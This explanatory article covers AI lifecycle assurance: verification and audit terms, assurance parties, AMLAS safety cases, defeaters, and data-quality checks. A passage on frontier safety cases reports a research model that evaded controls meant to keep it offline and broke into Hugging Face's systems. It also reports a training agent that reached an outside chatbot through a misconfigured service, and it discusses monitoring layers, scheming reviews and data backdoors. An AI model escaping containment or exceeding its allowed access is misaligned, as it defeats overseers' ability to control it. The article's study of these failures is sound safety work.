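# Lifecycle assurance of AI systems: justifying trust from data collection to external audit

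## What it means to assure an AI system, and at which stages

AI assurance is the work of producing and examining evidence about an AI system so that other people can have justified confidence that it has stated properties. The evidence may be a test result, a record of who labelled the training images, a log of failures in use or an outside examiner's report. The people who need this confidence, such as a hospital buying diagnostic software or an insurer, usually cannot inspect the system themselves. Lifecycle assurance spreads the work over the system's whole life, from data collection through training and testing to monitoring in use and external audit.

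AI assurance draws on several older fields. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), and people in cyber security and quality management adopted it before anyone applied it to AI. Safety engineers contributed the assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, for a stated use and setting. Software engineers had long distinguished verification from validation. The vocabulary of certification began with manufactured goods, and the current international standard for it, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), still derives from definitions written for product certification. These fields used overlapping terms in different senses, and the inconsistency carried over into AI assurance.

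### The basic terms

Suppose a company builds a model that reads British road signs for a self-driving car. This example comes from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), the first survey of methods for obtaining assurance evidence about machine-learned components.

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. If the requirements call for the model to recognise 99% of stop signs in daylight, engineers test it on images that were not used in training and measure the share of signs it recognises. Validation is checking that the system does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. A model could pass verification but fail validation if, for example, trial drives showed that the car keeps missing temporary signs at roadworks, which nobody had included in the requirements.

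Evaluation is a looser term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, uses it for any activity that measures or analyses properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. Plotting how the sign reader's error rate rises as rain gets heavier is an evaluation, even without a pass mark. An audit examines a system or organisation against set criteria and reports the findings. For example, an auditor might check the labelling records against the company's rule that two people must label every image, and report that some batches had only one labeller.

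Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a system or organisation meets specified requirements. An independent testing institute could certify the sign reader, for example. If the company issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration". Assurance includes all these activities, as well as communicating their results to decision-makers.

The terms "validation" and "verification" can confuse people who read across fields. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for the frequent checks they run during training to tune the training algorithm. Ashmore and colleagues warn that this differs fundamentally from an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its users. A high score on a "validation set" therefore helps engineers build the model but isn't evidence that it meets users' needs. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming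 any specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in a training run, whether or not the claim appeared in a list of requirements.

### Property, use and setting

"Trustworthy" covers several properties, so a system can't be assessed for it with a single check. In 2019, an expert group of the European Commission divided trustworthiness into seven principles, including technical robustness, privacy, transparency and fairness. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviews ways to score systems against these principles. It reports established measures for fairness, but mostly starting points for the other six.

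The properties also conflict with one another. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a review by researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com, cites work in which making a model more resistant to deliberately misleading inputs tended to lower its overall accuracy, and other work in which robustness and fairness harmed each other during training. A developer can thus improve one property while damaging another, and an overall verdict of "trustworthy" would hide that trade-off.

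How a model is used matters as much as its properties. An odd word from a translation service passes almost unnoticed, while a comparable error in a medical diagnosis can injure someone. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson point out in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, their guidance for engineers, that the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another. They add that a safety-critical system must tolerate the occasional wrong output from its model. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends partly on the system around it.

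Data must also suit the setting in which the system will be used. In the journal version of their survey, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) treat the relevance of a data set as a matter of validation, and its completeness, balance and accuracy as matters of verification. A collection of German road signs could be balanced and perfectly labelled, but it would still be wrong for a car on UK roads.

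Practitioners can also disagree about a kind of data and both be right, if they have different uses in mind. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations and heard opposite views on synthetic data, which is generated by a program rather than recorded from the world. One practitioner trusted synthetic depth measurements more than real outdoor ones because the real ones were unreliable. Another dismissed AI-generated text as training material for large models, calling it "not authentic data".

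One example of a checkable claim is that a model misreads fewer than one speed-limit sign in a thousand when it advises a human driver on UK roads in daylight. The claim also needs a date. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers change frontier systems so often that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds.

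### The stages

A lifecycle stage is one phase in a system's life. Ashmore and colleagues divided the life of a machine-learned component into four.

Data management starts from the requirements for the model. Engineers collect samples, clean and label them, add artificial samples where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain, and analyse the data to find what is missing. This stage produces a training set and a separate verification set that the development team should not train on. In model learning, engineers choose a type of model, define a loss function (a formula that measures the model's error), set the parameters of the training algorithm and train the model. If performance stays poor, they go back for more or better data.

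Model verification checks how the trained model handles inputs that were not in its training data. Testers run the model on the verification set, which may include deliberately chosen difficult cases, and compare its error with the limits in the requirements. For some properties, they can also attempt a mathematical proof. If the model fails, the details of the failure determine whether the work returns to training or to the data. Model deployment then covers integrating the model into a larger system, monitoring it and updating it. Data from operation feed back into the first stage, so the four stages repeat.

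Li and colleagues described much of the same lifecycle in different words and added a management stage. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Four stages (2019) | Main work | What comes out | Nearest of the five stages (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Collecting, labelling, augmenting and analysing data | A training set and a separate verification set | Data preparation |
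| Model learning | Choosing a model and training it | A trained model | Algorithm design |
| Model verification | Testing, and sometimes formal proof | A verification result | Development |
| Model deployment | Integration, monitoring, updating | A working system and fresh operational data | Deployment |
| No equivalent | Documentation, auditing, cooperation and information sharing | Records, audit findings, shared accounts of incidents | Management |

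Ashmore and colleagues described what an engineering team does to a model. The management stage also involves people outside that team. Documentation and auditing let them examine the work, and information sharing lets other companies learn from it. Li and colleagues give the example of the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so, which developers can consult to avoid repeating others' mistakes. They also want feedback to run between all five stages, including management.

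Both schemes fit a model built for one job better than they fit today's general-purpose models. Engineers can derive a sign reader's requirements from those for the car. But a company that adapts somebody else's large pre-trained model usually cannot examine the early stages, a problem Li and colleagues had already noticed. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, fit the schemes even less well because they gather and store information while they run. One architect told Gopinath and colleagues about a coding agent with corrupted memory that responded strangely until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Checking the training data would not have found this fault, because it arose in use. Only three of the interviewees discussed agent memory in any depth, so this early report doesn't show how common the problem is.

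### Why the checks follow the stages

It would be simpler to wait for the finished system and test it hard. There are good reasons why that falls short.

In ordinary software, a reviewer can compare a requirement with the lines of code that implement it. In machine learning, as Ashmore and colleagues put it, the data encode the requirements. Training produces a huge array of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the system will do. An engineer whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed described a driving model that goes directly from camera images to control of the car as "just a bunch of tensors", or arrays of numbers. Such a model can learn the wrong lesson from its examples and associate a red light with moving forward. No line of code contains the fault, so engineers have to experiment by changing something and comparing the versions. The interviewees did trace failures to their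 causes this way, but the process was slow and costly.

A fault introduced at one stage can also pass undetected into later ones. One interviewee worked with lidar data, the point clouds produced by a laser scanner, in which human annotators mark road lanes. If an annotator misplaces a marking, the automatic check does not detect it, and there are far too many markings for people to inspect each one. The model then trains on the error. Other interviewees explained that such a defect can pass through several stages that all look correct because different teams own the data source, the model and the check, and no one is responsible for the whole process. Nine of the 16 interviewees worked on automotive and other safety-critical AI, so the interviews explain how faults spread but do not show how often this happens in other fields.

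A final test may miss a labelling mistake that runs through both the training set and the verification set, because a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. This is a strong reason to produce the two sets independently, and only someone who examines the data stage can confirm that the developers did so. Gopinath and colleagues use "lifecycle assurance" for this data side of the work, meaning evidence that data can support a specific claim about an AI system. The wider sense adds evidence from every other stage, which someone must then combine into one argument. The AMLAS method, developed at the University of York, sets out a procedure for doing this.

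### Evidence about the process and about the outcome

The sign reader's labelling records are evidence about the process, as are records of who approved the release and which risks the team considered. Its error rate is evidence about the outcome, as are test failures and behaviour in use. Outcome evidence is direct, but it covers only the situations that somebody tried. Process evidence also bears on situations that nobody tried, but only indirectly, because how carefully a team works does not fully determine how good its model is.

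In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present an assessment framework, built at Carnegie Mellon University, that covers both process and outcomes. They acknowledge that they do not establish a causal link between the two. They rely on the widely accepted premise that design and governance shape how a system later behaves, and say that a rigorous demonstration would take long-running studies across many fields. The premise is reasonable but remains an assumption, and a certificate based on process evidence alone depends heavily on it.

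The same distinction underlies a disagreement over the word "audit". Kim and colleagues write that in business accounting, an audit checks a firm's statements and records against its activities, while assurance also examines the processes that produced the records. Applying this to AI, they say an audit looks for faults in outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines processes, runs throughout the lifecycle and aims for improvement. They treat audits as one major element of assurance. The UK government likewise lists bias audits and compliance audits among several assurance techniques.

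Others define audit and assurance differently. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for the activity and "assurance" for the confidence it produces, which they grade in four AI Assurance Levels. Their audits cover governance, security practices and systems that a company uses only internally, which is most of what Kim and colleagues would call assurance. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European AI law, treats risk assessment and conformity assessment as types of audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the term "assurance audit" for examinations in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite outcome, such as pass or fail.

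Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the word "assurance" partly for its tone. Their contrast between punitive audits and constructive assurance looks like the weakest part of their scheme, since Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include recommendations too. The dispute over scope matters more in practice. "Audited" may mean that someone measured a finished product, or that someone spent weeks inside the company that made it. The UK government treats an audit as one activity within assurance, which allows for both meanings, provided that the auditor states what the examination covered.

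### First, second and third parties

Evidence also varies with who produces it, and ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of assessment. In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the organisation that provides the system or is itself being assessed. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the system, such as a city government testing a product before buying it. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the system. For the sign reader, the three assessors could be the company's own test team, a car maker that wants to install the model, and a testing institute with no stake in either company.

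In hard cases, the classification depends on who controls the work. A consultant who performs an internal audit on the company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. Less obviously, ISO/IEC treat regulators who enforce product law for consumers as representing a user interest, which makes them second parties.

Writers on AI do not all follow this scheme. Kim and colleagues call an assessor third-party if the person is outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. *Addressing the regulatory gap* is stricter and requires that the assessor have no contractual relationship with the developer, which would exclude an audit firm that the developer hires. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design AI audits, notes that some people would call a hired auditor third-party but not "external", because of who pays, while others use the two words interchangeably.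 It also notes that investigations by journalists, academics and non-profit groups have exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems, although these are not conventionally counted as audits.

Assessors who are more independent of a company tend to have less access to the evidence. The company's own staff can see the training data, the code and the internal arguments, but they have reasons to reach a favorable conclusion. Outsiders don't have those reasons, but Brundage and colleagues observe that they often lack the information they would need to judge the risk.

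## Assurance cases: joining evidence from all stages into one argument

A hospital choosing diagnostic software may receive labelling records, a test report and a certificate, and still not know whether the software is safe for its patients. An assurance case supplies the reasoning that connects such evidence to a claim about the system. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and fields from healthcare to high-rise building safety have since adopted them.

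### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

Suppose a company sells a tool that scans chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, a condition that can kill quickly, and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. (The tool and all the figures for it below are invented.) The radiologist still reads every image, but if the tool misses a collapsed lung, the patient may wait for hours.

The company's top claim is that the tool is acceptably safe for sorting adult chest X-rays in the emergency departments of five named hospitals. No single test could establish that, so the company splits it into sub-claims, for example that the tool flags enough of the collapsed lungs, and that it does so even for patients too ill to stand. It keeps splitting until each claim is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly.

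Evidence still needs an argument to connect it to the claim. A test report may show that the tool missed 4% of collapsed lungs, but somebody has to explain why 4% is low enough and why the test images are representative of patients at these five hospitals. Case authors sometimes skip this step. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for AI safety cases in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

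The case must also state its context and assumptions. Here the context includes "adult" and "five named hospitals". One assumption is that a radiologist looks at the front of the queue within half an hour. If the night shift is too short-staffed for that, the top claim may be false even though every test result is correct.

Many companies draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. A claim appears as a "goal", the method of splitting it into smaller claims as a "strategy", and a piece of evidence as a "solution", with context and assumptions attached at the side.

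### The six stages of AMLAS

A team can use the York method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), to build such a case for one machine-learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in six stages. Two define what "safe" means for the component, and the other four match the lifecycle stages of Ashmore and colleagues. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template argument that the team completes using its own documents. The team does this work alongside development and may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

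| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component meets its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | Measurable requirements for the model; results of validating them | The model's requirements capture the intent of the allocated ones |
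| 3. Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements; development data and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The way the team developed the model was sufficient |
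| 5. Model verification | The model and its requirements; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the verification data | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in development |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; the platform's specification | A log of deployment assumptions; a platform validation report; integration test results | The component still meets its requirements inside the working system |

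Scoping the triage tool begins with the hospitals. Suppose they take 40,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 400 show a collapsed lung, and their clinicians decide that at most 20 of those 400 patients may wait in the ordinary queue. The tool must then flag at least 95% of them. A tool that flagged every image would meet this requirement, so the clinicians also cap false alarms at 10% of the other 39,600 images, or about 11 a day. Both requirements are independent of machine learning and would apply equally to a nurse who sorted the images by hand. Paterson and colleagues do the same for a car that must obey stop signs. They start from the number of signs a careful human driver might miss in 1,000 miles, and derive a requirement that the detector find a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. In both examples, the argument depends on an earlier safety analysis having identified the right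 hazards, which AMLAS doesn't check.

At the next stage, engineers turn these needs into measurable requirements for the model. An average of 95% could hide a group of patients for whom the tool fails. Hospital staff X-ray the sickest patients lying down, often with a portable machine, and a collapsed lung is harder to see in these images. The team therefore requires 95% for these patients separately. Under AMLAS, this is a robustness requirement, and every case should include some alongside performance requirements. Radiologists could review the numbers to validate them, or the team could replay a month of the real queue with a simulated tool that misses one collapsed lung in twenty and measure how long the patients it misses wait.

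Data management then produces three separate sets of X-rays. Developers train models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data, while a different team collects and guards the verification data. The assurance case must include an argument that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the requirements, including that they contain plenty of images from portable machines.

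Because training is partly random, repeated runs give different models, and several may pass the internal test. One might flag 97% of collapsed lungs with 9% false alarms, and another 96% with 5%. The developers choose between them and record their reasons in the development log. This log is the main support for the learning claim, so the evidence for that claim is largely about the development process.

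In the verification stage, testers look for failures, so their images don't have to be balanced and should over-represent hard but realistic cases, such as underexposed pictures. Mathematical proof can sometimes supplement the tests. In an illustration by Paterson and colleagues, a sign detector keeps its required performance until simulated fog passes a level of 0.5, so the team must argue that real fog stays below that level. Such a proof covers only small changes to the images in the verification set, and the technique can't yet handle many of the networks that industry uses.

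A model that passes its verification tests may still get worse when engineers install it. If the hospital's hardware needs a compressed version, which stores each number less precisely, the team reruns the tests on that hardware. The deployment claim also depends on monitoring. Some monitoring is automatic, such as an alert when the images no longer look like those the tool was built for, but people have to do the rest. Clinicians using an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer found a hazard that the designers hadn't listed: the system correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue. The team then went back to the hazard analysis on which its scoping stage depended.

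### How doubt accumulates

The top claim needs all six of these claims. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, so that the failure of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all six are true is

0.95^6 = 0.735.

The six claims are probably not independent, since a company that labels carelessly may also test carelessly. But reviewers can calculate a minimum probability that all six are true without knowing how the claims depend on one another. The probability that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate doubts, 6 × 0.05 = 0.30, so the probability that all six are true is at least 0.70. It is that low only if no two claims can be false together, and it rises to 0.95 if the claims can only be false all at once. To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole argument regardless of dependence, reviewers would need about 99.2%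 confidence in every claim.

These numbers describe the strength of the argument more than the quality of the tool. If the labels turn out to be poor, the tool may still work well, but the case no longer shows that it does. The sum also assumes that the six claims, if true, would establish the top claim. If reviewers have a 5% doubt about that assumption too, the minimum drops to 0.65.

The 95% is the least reliable part of the calculation because it is somebody's judgement. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) cites a literature review that found people mostly assess safety evidence qualitatively. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the calculus of confidence as "very much a research topic". The arithmetic still shows that a long chain of fairly good claims can make a rather weak case.

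### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A specific objection is often more useful than a percentage. A reviewer of the triage case might notice that most of the patients with collapsed lungs in the images had already been treated, so their X-rays show the drain that doctors insert to let the air out. The model may have learned to recognise drains, which the patients who most need the tool don't have yet. If the verification images came from the same source, a high score on them would prove little.

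This objection is an undercutting defeater, which means it gives a reason to doubt the argument without showing that the claim is false. A trial in which the tool missed 15% of untreated collapsed lungs would be a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that the claim is false. The company can answer the objection by testing the tool only on untreated patients. If the tool still flags 96% of collapsed lungs, the company records the objection and the answer in the assurance case. If it flags 85%, the company needs new training data.

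*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes the search for defeaters central to its method. Case writers first build the positive argument and may attach probabilities to it. They then look for defeaters and try to resolve each one. Someone must explicitly accept any that remain before the case is complete. The goal is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible doubt is left that could change the conclusion. The writers keep the defeaters and their treatment in the case so that later readers can see which objections were considered.

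The doubts that remain about an assurance case can have different sources. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses Bloomfield and Rushby's categories, which cover gaps in the logic, weak evidence, and steps that are logically valid but unsound in the actual setting. It also discusses doubts about the world outside the case. For the triage tool, one such doubt is whether a hospital will replace its X-ray machines next year. More testing today would not remove that doubt, but monitoring could detect the change if it happens.

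Some methods try to turn defeaters into a score. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one that counts resolved defeaters, so a case with 18 of 20 resolved scores 18|20. The count doesn't reflect how serious each defeater is, and an author could improve the ratio by adding defeaters that are easy to resolve. *Certus* (2025) describes a more careful method, a language for writing confidence assessments in which a defeater lowers confidence in the claim above it. Software checks the authors' formulas against 12 rules for handling defeaters, but the authors must still judge how strong each defeater is.

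### Confirmation bias and paper safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, because the value of safety work comes from looking for hazards.

The standard example of a failed assurance case is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report of the official inquiry, found that the fleet's recent safety case, prepared mainly by the manufacturer BAE Systems, had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe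 because it had been in service for some 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open", and the Ministry of Defence accepted the work regardless.

Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to keep the practice but use shorter "risk cases", written closer to the people who operate the equipment. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later rejected that idea, although some AI researchers have revived it. Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases by arguing that a proper one gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that "paper safety" results from doing it badly. They give the same answer to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The answer is fair, but it doesn't help a regulator tell whether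 a long safety case is a proper one or paper safety.

Assurance 2.0 offers a better reply to Leveson because it requires authors to look for defeaters, which are reasons their argument might be wrong. But the Nimrod safety case listed many unresolved hazards, and the aircraft was still lost. Defeaters help when someone with no stake in the answer has the time to look for them and the power to delay the project.

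Reviewing an assurance case takes a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while evading its overseers. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They checked the logic of the case, then built three structured arguments against it, called counter-cases. Reviewers of longer industrial cases may first have to find the argument. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) mentions the "industrial archaeology" this can require, which is harder when authors assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

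Researchers have mostly not measured whether this effort makes systems safer. Engineers have applied AMLAS to a tool that recommends doses for sepsis patients, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and a wildfire alert system. These projects show that teams can follow the method, but not how many faults it catches that ordinary development would miss. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability", and their ongoing case studies will give qualitative results. They also list basic questions as open, including how to define precise measures for safety requirements. The long use of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power is weak evidence that they improve safety, because those industries adopted many other safety practices too.

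### Safety cases for frontier models

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn one task from labelled examples, and its main scope excludes large language models. A general-purpose model would first cause difficulty at the scoping stage, because it has no single job or environment. Frontier developers have adopted the idea of a safety case but not AMLAS's step-by-step method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety policies.

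Feakins and colleagues argue that most of this work begins too late, because it justifies releasing a finished model on the basis that tests found nothing dangerous. They say nobody certifies an aircraft engine that way, because an engine's safety comes from design decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. In AMLAS terms, the typical frontier case contains a good deal of evidence from stage 5 and little from stages 2 to 4.

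In July 2026, one of OpenAI's research models got around the controls meant to keep it offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since moved towards earlier safety cases. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

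OpenAI followed with a broader account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. OpenAI relies on four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research it depends mainly on restriction and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model's own behaviour to prevent harm. After release it relies more on that behaviour and on blocking. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI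 Foundation's board oversees them, so the final judgement is first-party.

The triage case fails if any one of its six claims fails, whereas a layered defence can work as long as one layer holds. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same problems. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the restriction by using a badly configured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. That delay is a defeater for any claim that monitoring makes up for leaks. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitors detect internet access, and a central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

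Some critics doubt that safety cases can support such important decisions. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticizes a rule that would let a company deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that it is safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to let development continue, and would approve dangerous models. Westover adds that a rule about deployment ignores other dangers, such as the theft of an unreleased model.

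The objection about deployment applies less to OpenAI's plans, which also cover training. The objection about knowledge is harder to answer, and OpenAI partly concedes it by using the word "aspirational". The claim about how auditors would behave under pressure is a prediction, though the Ministry of Defence's acceptance of an unfinished Nimrod case is a discouraging precedent. Westover would prefer limits that don't depend on a safety argument, such as a six-month wait before companies may use a new model for AI research. A wait would avoid the problem of judging weak cases, but it would delay safe models for as long as dangerous ones.

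## Checking how data were collected, labelled and prepared

One of the six claims in an AMLAS assurance case is that the data are good enough to develop and verify the model. For Ashmore and colleagues, this means the data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The invented example of an X-ray triage tool can show how a team checks for each of these.

### Relevance, completeness and balance

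Data are relevant if they resemble the inputs the system will receive in its intended use. The most direct way to get such data is to sample at random from that use, for instance from all the adult chest X-rays that the five emergency departments took in a year. If the images come from elsewhere, the team can compare them with the hospitals' records. If 30% of the hospitals' X-rays come from portable machines but only 5% of the collected ones do, the team needs more portable images or a good reason why the difference doesn't matter. The team also has to trust the source, because an attacker can plant examples that make a model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses. In 2019 Ashmore and colleagues listed detecting such backdoors as an unsolved problem.

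Completeness means that the data cover the range of conditions, including unusual combinations. Besides normal operation, Ashmore and colleagues want teams to consider inputs that arise when another part of the system fails and inputs that an attacker designs. In their example, a fly on a camera lens belongs to normal operation and a cracked lens to failure. An X-ray collection might include many portable images and many patients over 80, but no portable images of patients over 80. Cross-tabulating image type and age would reveal that gap, but this method can't reveal a condition that nobody recorded.

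Sometimes the recording process causes gaps in the data. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners between April and June 2026, including a product owner who works with data from vehicle fleets. The product owner explained that the most severe crashes destroy the vehicle's recording hardware. A team could therefore study 10,000 crashes and not notice that it lacked the worst tenth, which by the product owner's estimate accounts for 95% of fatal accidents. The data would pass every internal check, so finding the gap requires an outside source, such as police records.

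Balance is the easiest property to measure because it only requires counting. In a random sample of 40,000 X-rays, about 400 show a collapsed lung, so a model that called every image normal would be 99% accurate but miss every case. The team should also count within subgroups, since those 400 might include only 12 women X-rayed on portable machines. The team can then collect more of the rare images or give them extra weight in training. It is fine to train on a set in which half the patients have a collapsed lung, but the team should still measure false alarms on the mix of patients the hospital sees. Ashmore and colleagues add that an imbalance in a feature such as age is easy to detect, but that predicting its effect on the model was an open problem.

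### Accurate records and accurate labels

The accuracy checks that take the least effort run automatically on every record. A schema check confirms that each record has the required fields in the required format, and a range check confirms that the values are plausible. Together they would catch a missing patient number, an age of 430 or an entirely black image, but not a plausible value that is wrong, such as the label "collapsed" on an image of a healthy lung.

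To check labels, the team can have two people label the same images independently and measure how far they agree. Plain percentages mislead when a condition is rare. Suppose two radiologists each mark 20 of 2,000 X-rays as showing a collapsed lung, but have only 10 of those images in common. They disagree on 20 images and agree on 99%. Two people who each marked 1% of the images at random would already agree on 0.01² + 0.99² = 98.02% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

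κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.49 is a much fairer description of two experts who disagree about two-thirds of the images either of them marked as positive. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because both readers may miss the same faint signs. CT scans of some patients would provide a more independent check.

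Wrong labels also do more damage when a condition is rare. If 1% of the labels in the 40,000 X-rays are wrong at random, 396 normal images are labelled "collapsed lung", along with 396 of the 400 real cases. A perfect tool would flag only the real cases, so it would appear to miss half of the 792 images with that label.

Well-known test sets contain labelling errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag labels that looked wrong, then had five paid workers check each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items for the two largest collections. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed errors in 51% of the items they checked, which gave an estimated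 error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about 6% for the ImageNet photographs and about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the models had not flagged.

Correcting the test labels did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues compared. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. On ImageNet, a 6% rise in the share of mislabelled images would have been enough for ResNet-18, a small network, to beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A team that never corrects its test labels could not detect such a reversal and might choose the worse model.

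Practitioners now use a similar technique on training data. The engineer who told Gopinath and colleagues about misplaced lane markings trains a first model on the labels, runs it over all the data, and sends back for relabelling any sequence on which the model's error is unusually high. This checks far more data than human reviewers could. However, the model is trained on the same kind of labels, so it tends to reproduce their systematic mistakes. If every annotator places a certain marking too far to the left, the model will too, so the check will miss the error. The obvious safeguard is human review of a random sample that includes items the model did not flag. Another interviewee insisted that some human checking remains essential.

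The results of a label check can be used directly as evidence in an assurance case. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes software that links each check to the claim it supports and records the version of the data, the method, and how many suspect labels turned out to be wrong, so that an outside assessor can repeat the check. For test data, the claims to be supported are that the model has not seen them, that they represent the intended use, and that their labels are correct. Developers can easily get the first claim wrong.

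### Leakage between training and testing

Leakage occurs when a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, which inflates its measured performance. The simplest kind is a duplicate, an image that appears in both the training and test sets. Software can find exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes computed from each file's contents. To find copies that have been resized or saved again, it has to compare the pictures themselves, and this can flag images that are not copies. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) tested a common method for finding similar pictures on a collection of chest X-rays that contained no duplicates. The method flagged 93% of the test images, because chest X-rays look much alike.

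Leakage can also occur without any duplicates. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 patients with ten scans each, and an engineer assigns 80% of the 10,000 scans to training and 20% to testing at random. Take any scan in the test set. Each of that patient's other nine scans has a 0.2 chance of being in the test set too, so the chance that none of them is in the training set is about

0.2^9 = 0.000000512,

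or one in two million. Practically every one of the 2,000 test scans therefore comes from a patient whom the model has already met, and on average 7.2 of that patient's other scans are in the training set.

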